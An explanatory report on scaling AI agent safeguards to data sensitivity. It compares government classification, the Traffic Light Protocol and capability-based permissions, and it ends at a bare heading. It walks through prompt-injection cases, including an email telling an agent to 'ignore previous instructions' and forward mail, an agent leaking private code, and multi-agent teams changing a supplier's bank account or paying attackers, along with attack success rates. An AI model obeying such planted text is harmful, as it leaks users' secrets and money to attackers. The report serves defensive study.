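# Scaling AI safeguards to the sensitivity of the data an agent can touch

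## What does it mean to match an agent's safeguards to its data?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading their results and acting on them. A safeguard is any measure that limits or checks what an agent reads, sends or does. Organisations already protect information roughly in proportion to the harm its disclosure would do, so a company lets anyone read its brochure but only a few people open its salary file. Matching an agent's safeguards to its data means applying the same principle to agents, so that an agent handling secret records would work under stricter rules than one handling public pages.

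Matching safeguards to data is difficult because one agent often handles both more and less sensitive data within the same minute and then sends a message. Whether safeguards should depend on the data is also an open question. They could instead depend on the tools the agent may use, or the harm that a mistake in its task could do.

### The loop and the context window

A language model on its own only continues text. It cannot open a file or send an email. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, often called a harness, that can do those things. The developer describes the available tools in the text that goes to the model. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed form, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text. Willison's *How coding agents work* uses the example of a question about the weather in San Francisco. The model first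 outputs a short tagged request for that city's weather. The harness looks it up, appends "61°, Partly cloudy" and calls the model again so that it can answer.

Longer jobs repeat the cycle. *How the agent loop works*, documentation from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a session in which a programmer asks for a fix to failing tests. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it calls a tool to read the two relevant files. In the third, it edits one file and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth output contains no tool call, so the loop ends and the programmer gets a short report. A complex task can chain dozens of tool calls.

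The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the entire conversation each time. A model's context window is the text available to it when it produces its next output. In Anthropic's software, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and every tool input and output accumulate in the window across turns. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the general design, in which the harness keeps a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), and joins them into a single string for the model.

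A file that the agent opens in the second minute of a session is still in the model's context window in the tenth, when the agent drafts an unrelated email. If the window fills up, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary. That summary may omit specific instructions from early in the session, and it can still contain secrets from files the agent read.

### Prompt injection

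A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that an agent reads, meant to change what the agent does. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails on a project and send the summary to a manager. One of those emails contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The attacker can do this without access to the agent, as long as the agent reads the email.

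The weakness arises because the model receives what the user typed and what the agent fetched, whether from a mailbox or a spreadsheet, as "one undifferentiated token stream", in the words of *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026). Older software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed it by making the database treat form entries as data whatever they contain. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that no such fix may ever exist for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in division between instruction and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions or mark the outside text as data, and both help, but neither creates a firm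 division inside the model.

Real attacks look less crude than the textbook case. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. Among ordinary action points, it asks for an employee's name and address, states that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to process such profiles, and directs the assistant to submit the details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked the assistant to research that day's emails about new employees. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed. Each message carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary.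 Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

How often such attacks succeed depends on the model and on who measures it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a higher average rate, with 19.6% of attacked runs compromised according to a model acting as judge and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. OpenAI's GPT-5 still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the benchmark's attacked runs, often carrying out the planted instruction as if it were a required step, so a user who looks only at the finished work may not notice the attack.

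*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* gives a reason not to rely on any one of these percentages. On the same recordings, the measured attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the details of each call were checked. The models in the competition and in *INFUSE* are also older than today's best. But even a 0.5% success rate is one in 200 attempts, and emails cost an attacker almost nothing, so anyone who deploys an agent that reads outside text has to plan for some attacks to succeed.

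### What can be made stronger or weaker

Most of the available safeguards fall under six headings, and each has a range of settings.

| Safeguard | Light setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access | The agent can open whatever its user can open | The agent cannot open the data at all |
| Isolation | One agent and one context window for the whole job | A separate agent for the sensitive part, with its own window and no way to send anything out |
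| Restricted tools | Read, change and send, to any address | Read only, or send only to a fixed list |
| Automatic checks | A scan that raises a warning | A rule that blocks the action |
| Human approval | Only for payments and deletions | For every action |
| Logging | A list of tool calls | Everything the model received and produced, with someone reviewing it |

The earliest safeguard is to refuse the agent access to the data, since text that never enters the context window cannot leak from it. Isolation is a weaker form of this. In Anthropic's software, a developer can give part of a job to a second agent that starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final answer to the first, though that answer can still contain information that shouldn't be shared.

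Restricted tools and automatic checks apply when the model requests an action. Anthropic lets developers approve some tools in advance, block others, or allow a tool only for certain commands. They can also attach a hook, which is code that inspects each request and can reject it before anything runs. Because the hook is in the surrounding application and not in the context window, an injected instruction may change the model's requests but cannot rewrite the hook. Checks that try to recognise malicious text on its way in are weaker. OpenAI found that they usually miss fully developed attacks such as the restructuring email, because detecting one means detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

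Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* gives sending an email and completing a purchase as examples, and advises users to review the details before confirming. Logging comes last and doesn't stop an attack by itself, but David C recommends it because attackers usually have to refine an attack over several tries, and the failed tool calls can reveal them.

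The table deliberately omits rules written into the agent's instructions, such as "never disclose salaries". IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for digital industries, advises organisations to enforce approval through the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. The automatic summaries described above are one way an agent can lose such a rule.

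Running every agent under all the strict settings would have drawbacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that tighter rules lower the risk of a catastrophe but can also block harmless work, and that human approval adds expense and delay. An organisation therefore needs some measure for deciding when the added protection justifies these drawbacks.

### Sensitivity, permissions and stakes

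Developers can match an agent's safeguards to the sensitivity of its data, the permissions of its tools, or the stakes of its task. Sensitivity means how harmful disclosure of the data would be, or who may read it. Permissions are the agent's rights to use its tools, which software checks when the agent requests access. Stakes are the harm a wrong action could do, including how hard the action would be to undo.

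IMDA lists access to sensitive data, the scope of an agent's actions and their reversibility as separate factors in its risk assessment. These factors can vary independently. An agent that answers questions from the payroll file on its user's own screen, with no tool for sending or changing anything, combines very sensitive data with narrow permissions. An agent that maintains a company's public website may never handle sensitive data, but its permissions allow it to delete the site. The same permission to send email also allows an agent to send a lunch reminder or accept a contract.

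Organisations measure an agent's risk in different ways. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with its American, Canadian, British and New Zealand counterparts, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is to set the agent's autonomy according to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is. Dayos, a software company whose experience IMDA describes, went by the stakes of each type of IT request, scoring it on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse the error and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now resolves password resets without an engineer and does not touch security changes.

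The measures overlap because leaking a secret is itself a harm, which is enough to make sending one out a high-stakes act. Neither measure covers whether the data can be trusted. Costa and colleagues contrast a search of a corporate database, which returns confidential and trusted text, with a search of the public web, which returns public and untrusted text. The web text would rank lowest on a scale of secrecy, but it is much more likely to carry an attack. Data therefore needs both a sensitivity label, which records how harmful disclosure would be or who may read the data, and a trust label, which records whether the data comes from a source allowed to influence the agent's actions.

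OpenAI's engineers say an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action the agent can take that becomes harmful in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An agent that only reads strangers' emails, or only sends messages that its user dictates, gives an attacker only one of these.

### Ana's assistant

Ana, the head of personnel at a hypothetical company, has an agent that can open her files, read her mail and send messages. The agent has access to four items.

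| Item | Who may read it | Trusted source? |
|---|---|---|
| A press release | Anyone | Yes |
| A partner's notice about a security incident, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Company staff only | Yes |
| The payroll sheet | Ana and Ben, the finance chief | Yes |
| An email from an unknown sender | No restriction | No |

The middle column gives each item's reader set, the list of people or organisations allowed to read it. The partner's mark comes from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, FIRST's scheme for sharing security information. According to CISA, the US cyber security agency, the mark limits sharing to the recipient's own organisation.

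Ana asks the assistant to send a short update to an outside firm. The assistant opens all four items to see what is relevant, and the harness adds each to the same context window. The assistant then drafts two sentences and requests the email tool. Both sentences might come from the press release. But one might repeat a detail of the partner's incident, or the draft might include the salary figures because a line in the stranger's email asked for them. The request to send looks much the same in every case.

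If the most sensitive item sets the level of safeguards, the update is handled as strictly as the payroll sheet, even if it contains only public news. If permissions set it, the email goes out, because Ana gave the assistant the right to send email. If the stakes set it, somebody has to judge how bad a wrong message would be, which depends on what the message contains and where that information came from, and an email can't be recalled once it reaches another firm. The assistant has already asked to send the email, so the software around it must let it go, stop it or show it to Ana.

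## What do government classification and the Traffic Light Protocol ask of a reader?

Governments and security teams had rules about who may read what long before AI agents existed. Government classification grades information by the damage a leak would do, so it is the obvious model for safeguards that scale with sensitivity. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the source of the mark on the partner's notice in Ana's files, limits how far recipients may share information. The people who wrote these rules had human readers in mind, and some of their assumptions about those readers do not hold for an agent.

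### Three levels of damage

The American rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The full text is in *Classified National Security Information* (2009), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that checks how agencies apply the order. The order sets three classification levels, each based on the harm an official could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure.

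| Level | Expected damage to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The order doesn't define "serious" or "exceptionally grave" any further, but the official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weaknesses in infrastructure. An official with significant doubt about the right level has to choose the lower one. Classification also has to end, by default after ten years. Officials can extend it to 25 years, or longer for a few subjects such as the identities of human sources.

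A level is therefore one official's prediction about the harm of disclosure, and it doesn't cover the harm of using the information badly. A hospital's public table of drug doses would have no level, though an agent that changed a figure in it could kill someone.

The order also covers people who "reproduce, extract, or summarize" classified information, which is much of what an agent does with a file. They don't need the authority to classify anything themselves, but they must copy the source's markings onto the new document, list the sources if there are several, and take training at least every two years. They must also give their name and position, or a personal identifier, so if an agent writes the summary, someone has to decide whose name goes on it.

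### Clearance, need to know and compartments

A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. Before the person can see any of it, the order also requires them to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to have a need to know the information, which in practice means that their official work requires it. An officer who buys tanks may therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to open the file on a spy in a foreign ministry.

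Compartments narrow access further. Under the order, these are special access programs, which only a handful of senior officials can create without the President's authorisation. Unless a statute requires the program, the officials must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level won't protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small", and the agency head reviews each program every year. Intelligence agencies run a similar system called Sensitive Compartmented Information.

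Originator control lets the agency that produced classified information restrict where it goes next. By default, an American agency that receives another agency's classified information can pass it to a third agency if the new readers meet the three conditions for access. The originating agency can override this default by marking the document to require its permission first. Intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON for this.

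At Ana's company, the payroll sheet works like a small compartment. The company's lawyer may be as trustworthy as Ben but has no reason to see everyone's salary. Ana does have a reason, and her assistant can open whatever she can. But need to know depends on the task as well as the person. The update for the outside firm needed only the press release, and the assistant opened the payroll sheet only to check whether it was relevant. A government clerk who did the same with a classified file would have broken the need-to-know rule, even without sharing anything in it.

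### Secrets made from harmless parts

Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that no single item reveals. For example, a naval base's fuel orders, its cancelled leave and a port's berth bookings might each be unclassified, but someone who read them together could work out when a fleet will sail.

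This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the labels of individual files, because none of the files has the label the combination needs. Giving the output the strictest label among its inputs doesn't help, since the strictest of three public labels is still public. A person has to notice what the combination reveals. Few people have time to compare thousands of unclassified records, but an agent can do it in minutes, perhaps for a user who only wanted a summary. Companies have the same problem. Ana's calendar, a hotel booking and a list of visiting lawyers might together reveal a merger, though many employees can see each of them.

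### Britain's tiers and the attackers they assume

Britain classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. These tiers also reflect the damage a compromise would do, but the Cabinet Office's policy, *Government Security Classifications*, pairs each with the kind of attacker its protection has to withstand.

| Tier | Attackers the protection assumes |
|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Roughly those that a large private company faces, such as activists, competent lone hackers and most criminals |
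| SECRET | Determined and well-resourced attackers, including some organised crime groups and some states |
| TOP SECRET | Advanced states that make the material a priority and spend heavily on it over long periods |

Most government work falls under OFFICIAL. Some of it has an additional SENSITIVE marking, which calls for more care within the same tier.

Describing the attacker gives a security team something to design against. However, the tiers are based on the assumption that stealing better-protected information takes more skill and money, and prompt injection weakens that assumption. An attacker may only need to send an agent a persuasive email to make it forward a file. If the agent can read SECRET files and outside mail in the same session, a competent lone hacker has a route to material with protections designed for much stronger opponents. The usual defence is to keep SECRET material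 on separate networks that outside mail can't reach, and an agent connected to both sides would undo that separation.

British departments can also use the tiers to decide where AI is allowed at all. *Information governance*, from the environment department Defra, restricts a set of generative AI tools to OFFICIAL source material and warns that such tools send data to models hosted by Anthropic, OpenAI or other providers. Here the tier determines whether the tools can be used, but it doesn't make the checks on an agent gradually stricter as the material becomes more sensitive.

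### The Traffic Light Protocol, label by label

A company that discovers an attack on its network often wants to warn others without the news reaching the attacker or the press. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) lets it attach a short label that shows how widely recipients may share the warning. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, published version 2.0 in 2022, after incident response teams had used versions of the protocol for nearly two decades. Version 2.0 has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

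| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright |

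The Traffic Light Protocol gives "organisation", "client" and "community" special meanings. An organisation is a group with formal membership and common policies. A client is a person or body that receives cyber security services from the organisation, so an ordinary customer doesn't count. A community is a group with shared goals and informal trust. If the source doesn't name one, recipients should assume the cyber security community.

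CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) applies the definitions to particular cases. An employee of a multinational may not send TLP:AMBER+STRICT information to the parent company or a subsidiary without the source's permission. But the employee may use the information to protect those companies without sharing it, for instance by blocking an attacker's address on their behalf. A government agency that passes TLP:AMBER information to a client should change the label to TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise the client could pass it to its own service providers, who could pass it to their clients, until TLP:AMBER meant the same as TLP:GREEN.

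Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get explicit permission from the source. CISA suggests asking each time, agreeing on a list of further recipients in advance, or having the source add a caveat, a line of text that widens or narrows the label's usual audience. Ana therefore can't send the partner's notice to the outside firm unless the partner agrees.

Unlike formal classification, TLP has no legal force of its own, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol* (2022). A group can still make it binding on its members. FS-ISAC, a financial-sector information-sharing group, has put TLP into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. Elsewhere, someone who breaks the protocol mainly risks losing the trust of the people who send the warnings. The abstract of a talk on misreadings of TLP, in Wombatech's *Webinars and Online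 Training*, describes the lack of a clear accountability framework as a gap. It recommends that organisations also adopt ISO/IEC 27010:2015, an international standard that includes accountability mechanisms, and write a playbook for handling alleged violations.

### Harm, audience and action

Classification and TLP both run from open to closed, but a TLP label sets only who may see the information. Although FIRST advises sources to consider the risk to privacy, reputation and operations when they choose a label, it states that TLP is not a formal classification scheme and wasn't designed for rules on handling or encryption. A recipient could keep a TLP:RED note on an unlocked laptop without breaking any rule in the standard.

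Classification covers much more than TLP. The order forbids people to take classified information off official premises without authorisation, and it requires agencies to control how staff store, send and destroy it. INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute, says TLP doesn't apply to classified information.

Neither system uses its labels to set how closely to monitor what a reader does next. Another executive order, from 2011, requires American agencies to look for insiders who misuse classified networks, but a "Secret" label on a file doesn't determine whether a second person reviews the emails its reader sends afterwards. Reviewing what an agent sends is one of the main safeguards, and an organisation that copied either system would have to add it.

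The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) comes closer, because it limits what recipients may do with information as well as whom they may tell. Security teams use it alongside TLP, mostly for technical details of an attack, such as the address of the attacker's server. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing such details, includes PAP as one of its standard sets of labels.

| Label | What the recipient may do |
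|---|---|
| PAP:RED | Only things that nobody outside can detect, such as searching the organisation's own logs |
| PAP:AMBER | Passive checks as well, such as looking the address up in an outside database |
| PAP:GREEN | Active steps as well, such as contacting the server or blocking its traffic |
| PAP:CLEAR | Anything lawful |

These limits exist because an investigation can alert its target. Suppose the partner's notice contains the address of a suspicious website, and Ana asks her assistant whether the company is at risk. The assistant might open the site. It would not have sent the notice to anyone, but the attacker could see the visit in the server's records and conclude that somebody had found the site. PAP:RED and PAP:AMBER both prohibit that visit.

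A developer could translate PAP labels into tool restrictions fairly directly, by disabling web access whenever PAP:RED material is in the context window. But the labels only grade how visible an action is to an attacker, so they don't help in deciding whether an agent should delete a database or pay an invoice. They also don't specify when a person should approve an action.

### The reader that the rules assume

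Government classification relies mostly on officials vetting people before giving them access and on laws that can punish them if they leak. TLP relies on a lighter version of this, in which people share with those they trust and stop if that trust proves misplaced. Both systems can leave readers largely unsupervised as long as choosing them carefully and holding them to account works, but doing either with an agent is not straightforward.

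Vetting a person means examining their past conduct to predict how they will behave. A developer can test a model far more thoroughly than any investigator can test an applicant, by running it through thousands of invented situations and inspecting every response. But those results apply to the model under the test conditions. A prompt injection can change what an agent does halfway through a task, and the next version of the model may behave differently on the same files. People can be manipulated too, but different officials may not fall for the same lie, whereas a message that works on one agent may work on every agent that runs the same model.

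The rules also require readers to remember where they learned something. Someone who writes a summary from three reports has to know which sentences came from the Secret one, and someone who heard a warning at a TLP:RED meeting has to remember weeks later that it came from there, when a colleague asks about the same attack. People do this imperfectly. An agent's harness can do part of this better by keeping a list of every file the agent opened, but the list doesn't show which file a particular sentence in the output came from. An automatic summary of older messages can also keep a fact and drop its marking.

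TLP labels are especially easy to lose in this way because FIRST designed them for people to read. In an email or chat, the sender puts the label directly before the information and, where necessary, marks where the labelled text ends. The standard leaves developers of automated systems to decide how to handle the labels. If a developer does nothing, the model receives a TLP label only as text in its context window, and the label has an effect only if the model acts on it.

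An agent's ability to forget can also be useful. People can't forget a secret at will, which is one reason governments ask them to sign nondisclosure agreements. An agent can start its next task with an empty context window and retain nothing from the last one, as long as it has no persistent memory and can't read the old logs.

Punishment is the hardest part to transfer to an agent. The order requires everyone with access to receive training on the criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to protect classified information. An agent can't sign a nondisclosure agreement, lose a career or go to prison. The penalties would have to fall on people or companies, such as the user, the employer or the agent's developer, which gives them a reason to set the agent up carefully. But if the assistant puts salary figures into an email that Ana never saw, the threat of a penalty could have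 affected only her earlier decision to give it the file and permission to send email, so a person or a program has to check the email itself before it is sent.

### Is a hosted model a recipient?

Most agents use a hosted model, which runs on the operating company's computers. Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, one TLP:RED note in the context window could reach those computers dozens of times during a single task. It is unclear whether this counts as sharing the note. FIRST's standard and CISA's guide both date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and neither mentions AI. In its July to September newsletter, FIRST (2026) announced optional use cases as extra guidance for defenders and incident responders, but the announcement doesn't mention AI services either.

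Read literally, the Traffic Light Protocol restricts what a reader may share with a hosted model. TLP:RED is "for the eyes and ears of individual recipients only", and neither a model nor the company that runs it is one of those individuals. The nearest cases in CISA's guide concern outside service providers, and a company that operates a model looks much like one. An organisation that outsources its cyber security may not give the provider TLP:RED information, and it needs the source's permission to share TLP:AMBER or TLP:AMBER+STRICT information. The guide also requires permission before TLP:AMBER information goes to companies that provide other services, such as payments or a website.

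Ordinary email, however, suggests that a company can carry a message without becoming its recipient. Many organisations use a hosted mail service, which stores their messages on another company's computers, and FIRST's instructions for putting TLP labels in subject lines don't exclude hosted mail. A model's operator could likewise claim not to be a recipient if its contract prevented it from keeping the text, training on it or letting staff read it. The claim would be much weaker if the operator stored conversations and its employees could open them to look for abuse, because people outside the permitted audience could then read the text.

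An organisation can avoid the question about the operator by running a model on its own computers, but it still has to consider who else uses the agent. If a team shares one assistant with a lasting memory, a TLP:RED note from one member could later appear in an answer to another, which the label doesn't allow even between colleagues.

The existing advice is informal. *Safe LLM Research Workflow*, an online manual for people who research cyber threats, suggests that public TLP:CLEAR material may be suitable for external AI tools and warns against pasting sensitive incident data into public models. The manual is not binding on TLP users, and it does not say whether material with the middle labels can go into such tools.

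The source of the information can settle whether a hosted model may process it, since TLP lets the source add restrictions or grant wider permission. CISA's sample caveats already allow recipients to share with "any [domestic] organization" that provides them with cyber services, and bar those providers from using the information for other clients. Ana's partner could write a similar caveat allowing her company to process the notice with a hosted model whose operator keeps no copy. Without one, Ana would have to ask the partner before letting her assistant open the notice, because opening it sends the text to the operator, before the assistant drafts any email.

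## What can tool permissions prevent, and what do they miss?

Unlike TLP labels, tool permissions hold even when the model ignores them, so they can keep an agent away from data and tools that its task doesn't need. They are much weaker when a task needs both a secret and a way to send messages, because they don't control what the agent puts in a message.

### Access lists and capabilities

Most office systems use access lists. For example, a payroll sheet might have a list with two names, Ana and Ben, and the file server checks whether anyone who asks to open the sheet is on the list. A capability is instead an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it, so the server only has to check that the token is genuine. A link that opens a document for anyone who has it is a rough equivalent.

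Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, in a design for an operating system that several people's programs could share. Each computation had its own list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, for instance read it but not change it. A program referred to objects by their position in its list, so it couldn't even name an object that wasn't on it.

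An access list makes it easy to see who can open a particular file, while a list of capabilities shows everything that a particular program can do. The second kind of inventory is useful for an agent that might follow a stranger's instructions, because it sets a limit on the damage. (CaMeL, a design for protecting agents from prompt injection, also uses the word "capabilities", but for tags on pieces of data.)

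### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also contained the company's billing records.

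The compiler also let customers name a file for debugging output. One customer entered the name of the billing file. When the compiler tried to open it, the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. The compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

Every part of the system had worked as designed. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". It used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

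Capabilities would have removed the confusion. The compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied one for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have supplied one to the compiler.

An agent that logs in with all of its user's credentials is open to the same problem.

| | Tymshare's compiler | Ana's assistant |
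|---|---|---|
| Its own authority | Write to any file in its directory | Open Ana's files and send email as Ana |
| What the outsider supplies | The name of the billing file | An email that asks for the salaries |
| What the software checks | Can the compiler write to this file? | Can Ana open this sheet and send email? |
| Result | The billing records are lost | The salaries reach a stranger |

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an attack that took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent was reading a project's public list of issues, one of which contained an instruction to copy data from private projects into a public one. The agent's access token covered all of its user's projects, so it was able to copy the data.

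Hardy's solution only partly works for agents. A compiler's code can always use the customer's capability for the customer's output, but a model has no such fixed rule. An email can't give the assistant a new capability, but it can cause the model to use one that Ana supplied. Capabilities therefore protect an agent mainly by limiting how many rights it has.

### Narrowing a right before handing it on

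Suppose Ana's assistant asks a second agent to collect quotations from old press releases. If the assistant passes on all of Ana's rights, the second agent can open the payroll sheet too. The assistant should pass on only the right to read the press folder for the next ten minutes. Security engineers call this narrowing of rights attenuation. Dennis and Van Horn's design already included it, since a computation could give another only rights it had itself and could withhold some of them.

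OAuth, the most widely used system for giving software limited access to an account, supports tokens with narrow permissions, but *AIP* (2026) points out that only the server that issues a token can narrow it. An agent delegating part of a job has to go back to that server or pass on all of its own access. *CAPMAS* (2026) gives the example of a standard token that carries all of a user's rights, so an agent working on projects also receives the user's access to personnel records.

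Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder do the narrowing. They rely on a function called HMAC, which combines a key with some text to produce a short signature. Nobody can work out the key from the signature. For the second agent, the chain of signatures would look like this:

```
sig0 = HMAC(server's secret, "Ana's files")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "press folder only")
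sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "read only")
sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "expires at 10:10")
```

The second agent receives the four pieces of text but only the last signature, sig3. When it asks for a file, the server recalculates the chain from its secret and compares the result with sig3. If the agent deletes "read only" from the text, the signatures no longer match, and the agent can't calculate a valid replacement. It can still add a restriction before passing the token to a third agent.

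*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that narrows tokens further by issuing a new one for each tool call. In its bank transfer example, the token lasts 30 seconds and works once. An agent that passes a token to another agent can shorten the token's life or reduce the number of calls it allows, but can't increase either.

Agents can also have identities of their own. If the assistant logs in as Ana, the mail server logs everything the assistant sends under her name, and an administrator can't restrict the assistant without restricting Ana. In Alhindi's system, the core of the operating system labels every tool call with a number that identifies the agent making it, and the agent can't change that number. Other designs keep the passwords and tokens with an intermediary. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the intermediary checks each request and carries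 out the operation itself. An injected instruction then can't make the agent reveal a password, because the agent never had it.

### A policy for each task

Someone still has to decide which permissions a task needs. A phone app does roughly the same job every day, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. On the site, the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything, and its context window now contains text from the issue that an attacker might have written.

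*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) automates these decisions. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tool calls, including limits on details such as the recipient. Ordinary software then blocks any call that isn't on the list. The model can propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether each change would permit any call that the old list didn't. Changes that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect automatically.

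In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do what a colleague's to-do email says. A model writes the list of what the agent is allowed to do, which at first only includes searching for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This change needs approval because it widens the list. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name, which doesn't need approval because it narrows the list. One of the recent emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the instruction misleads the model, adding permission to send email would widen the list, so whoever approves changes could refuse it.

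Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before. In these tests, the researchers imitated a careless user by approving every proposed widening of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial list and each widening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of changes needed review.

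Later tests support the approach, though the benefit depends on the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in a separate run of Progent with handwritten policies on AgentDojo. Suresh and Gao also recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo when they used their tokens with the newer GPT-5.4. But in a small test for *aiAuthZ* (2026), two 2026 models resisted all 20 banking attacks without any outside protection. Adding a strict list of approved payees only made them less useful. It blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. All 20 attacks used the same published style, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

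Writing a permission policy is harder than enforcing it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, a benchmark on which leading models could both withhold access a task required and grant access it didn't. Some tasks also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which other software reaches Microsoft 365 data. For about 30% to 33% of tasks, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient, and each allowed something the other didn't. Removing any permission from either set would make the task fail. A person or program then has to judge which extra access is less dangerous, and that may depend on the data it exposes.

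### Attacks that need no extra rights

Alhindi's own experiment measured how often attacks still succeed when an agent has only the tools it needs. He ran GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks and enforced the permissions with seL4, a small operating-system core. The attack success rate fell from 48% with every tool available to 7% with only the tools in the benchmark's own solution to each task. The 7% is a best case, because an administrator who didn't know the task in advance would probably have granted more tools.

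Every attack that still succeeded used only tools that the user's task required. In about half of them, the agent had the payment tool because it needed to pay a bill, and it paid the attacker instead. Alhindi also tested the worst case by replacing the model with a script that tried everything the attacker wanted. The permissions stopped 73% of those attacks, and the other 27% needed only tools that the task required.

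A tighter policy can stop some of these attacks by limiting who can receive the money. Suresh and Gao's system rejects a payee whose name appears only in untrusted text, such as a note on an old transaction, and accepts one that the user named. This check requires more than a simple permission because the software must track where the name came from.

Dividing the work among several agents, each with fewer permissions, doesn't solve the problem either. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. Only one agent could read suppliers' emails, and it had no other tool. He then sent the team an email with a genuine invoice and a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents passed the note along until it reached the coordinator, which could edit the bank's list of payees. In seven of those runs, the coordinator changed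 the account. The permissions controlled which tools each agent could use, but not the text that the agents sent one another. When Alhindi replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, the account wasn't changed in any of 40 runs.

### EchoLeak

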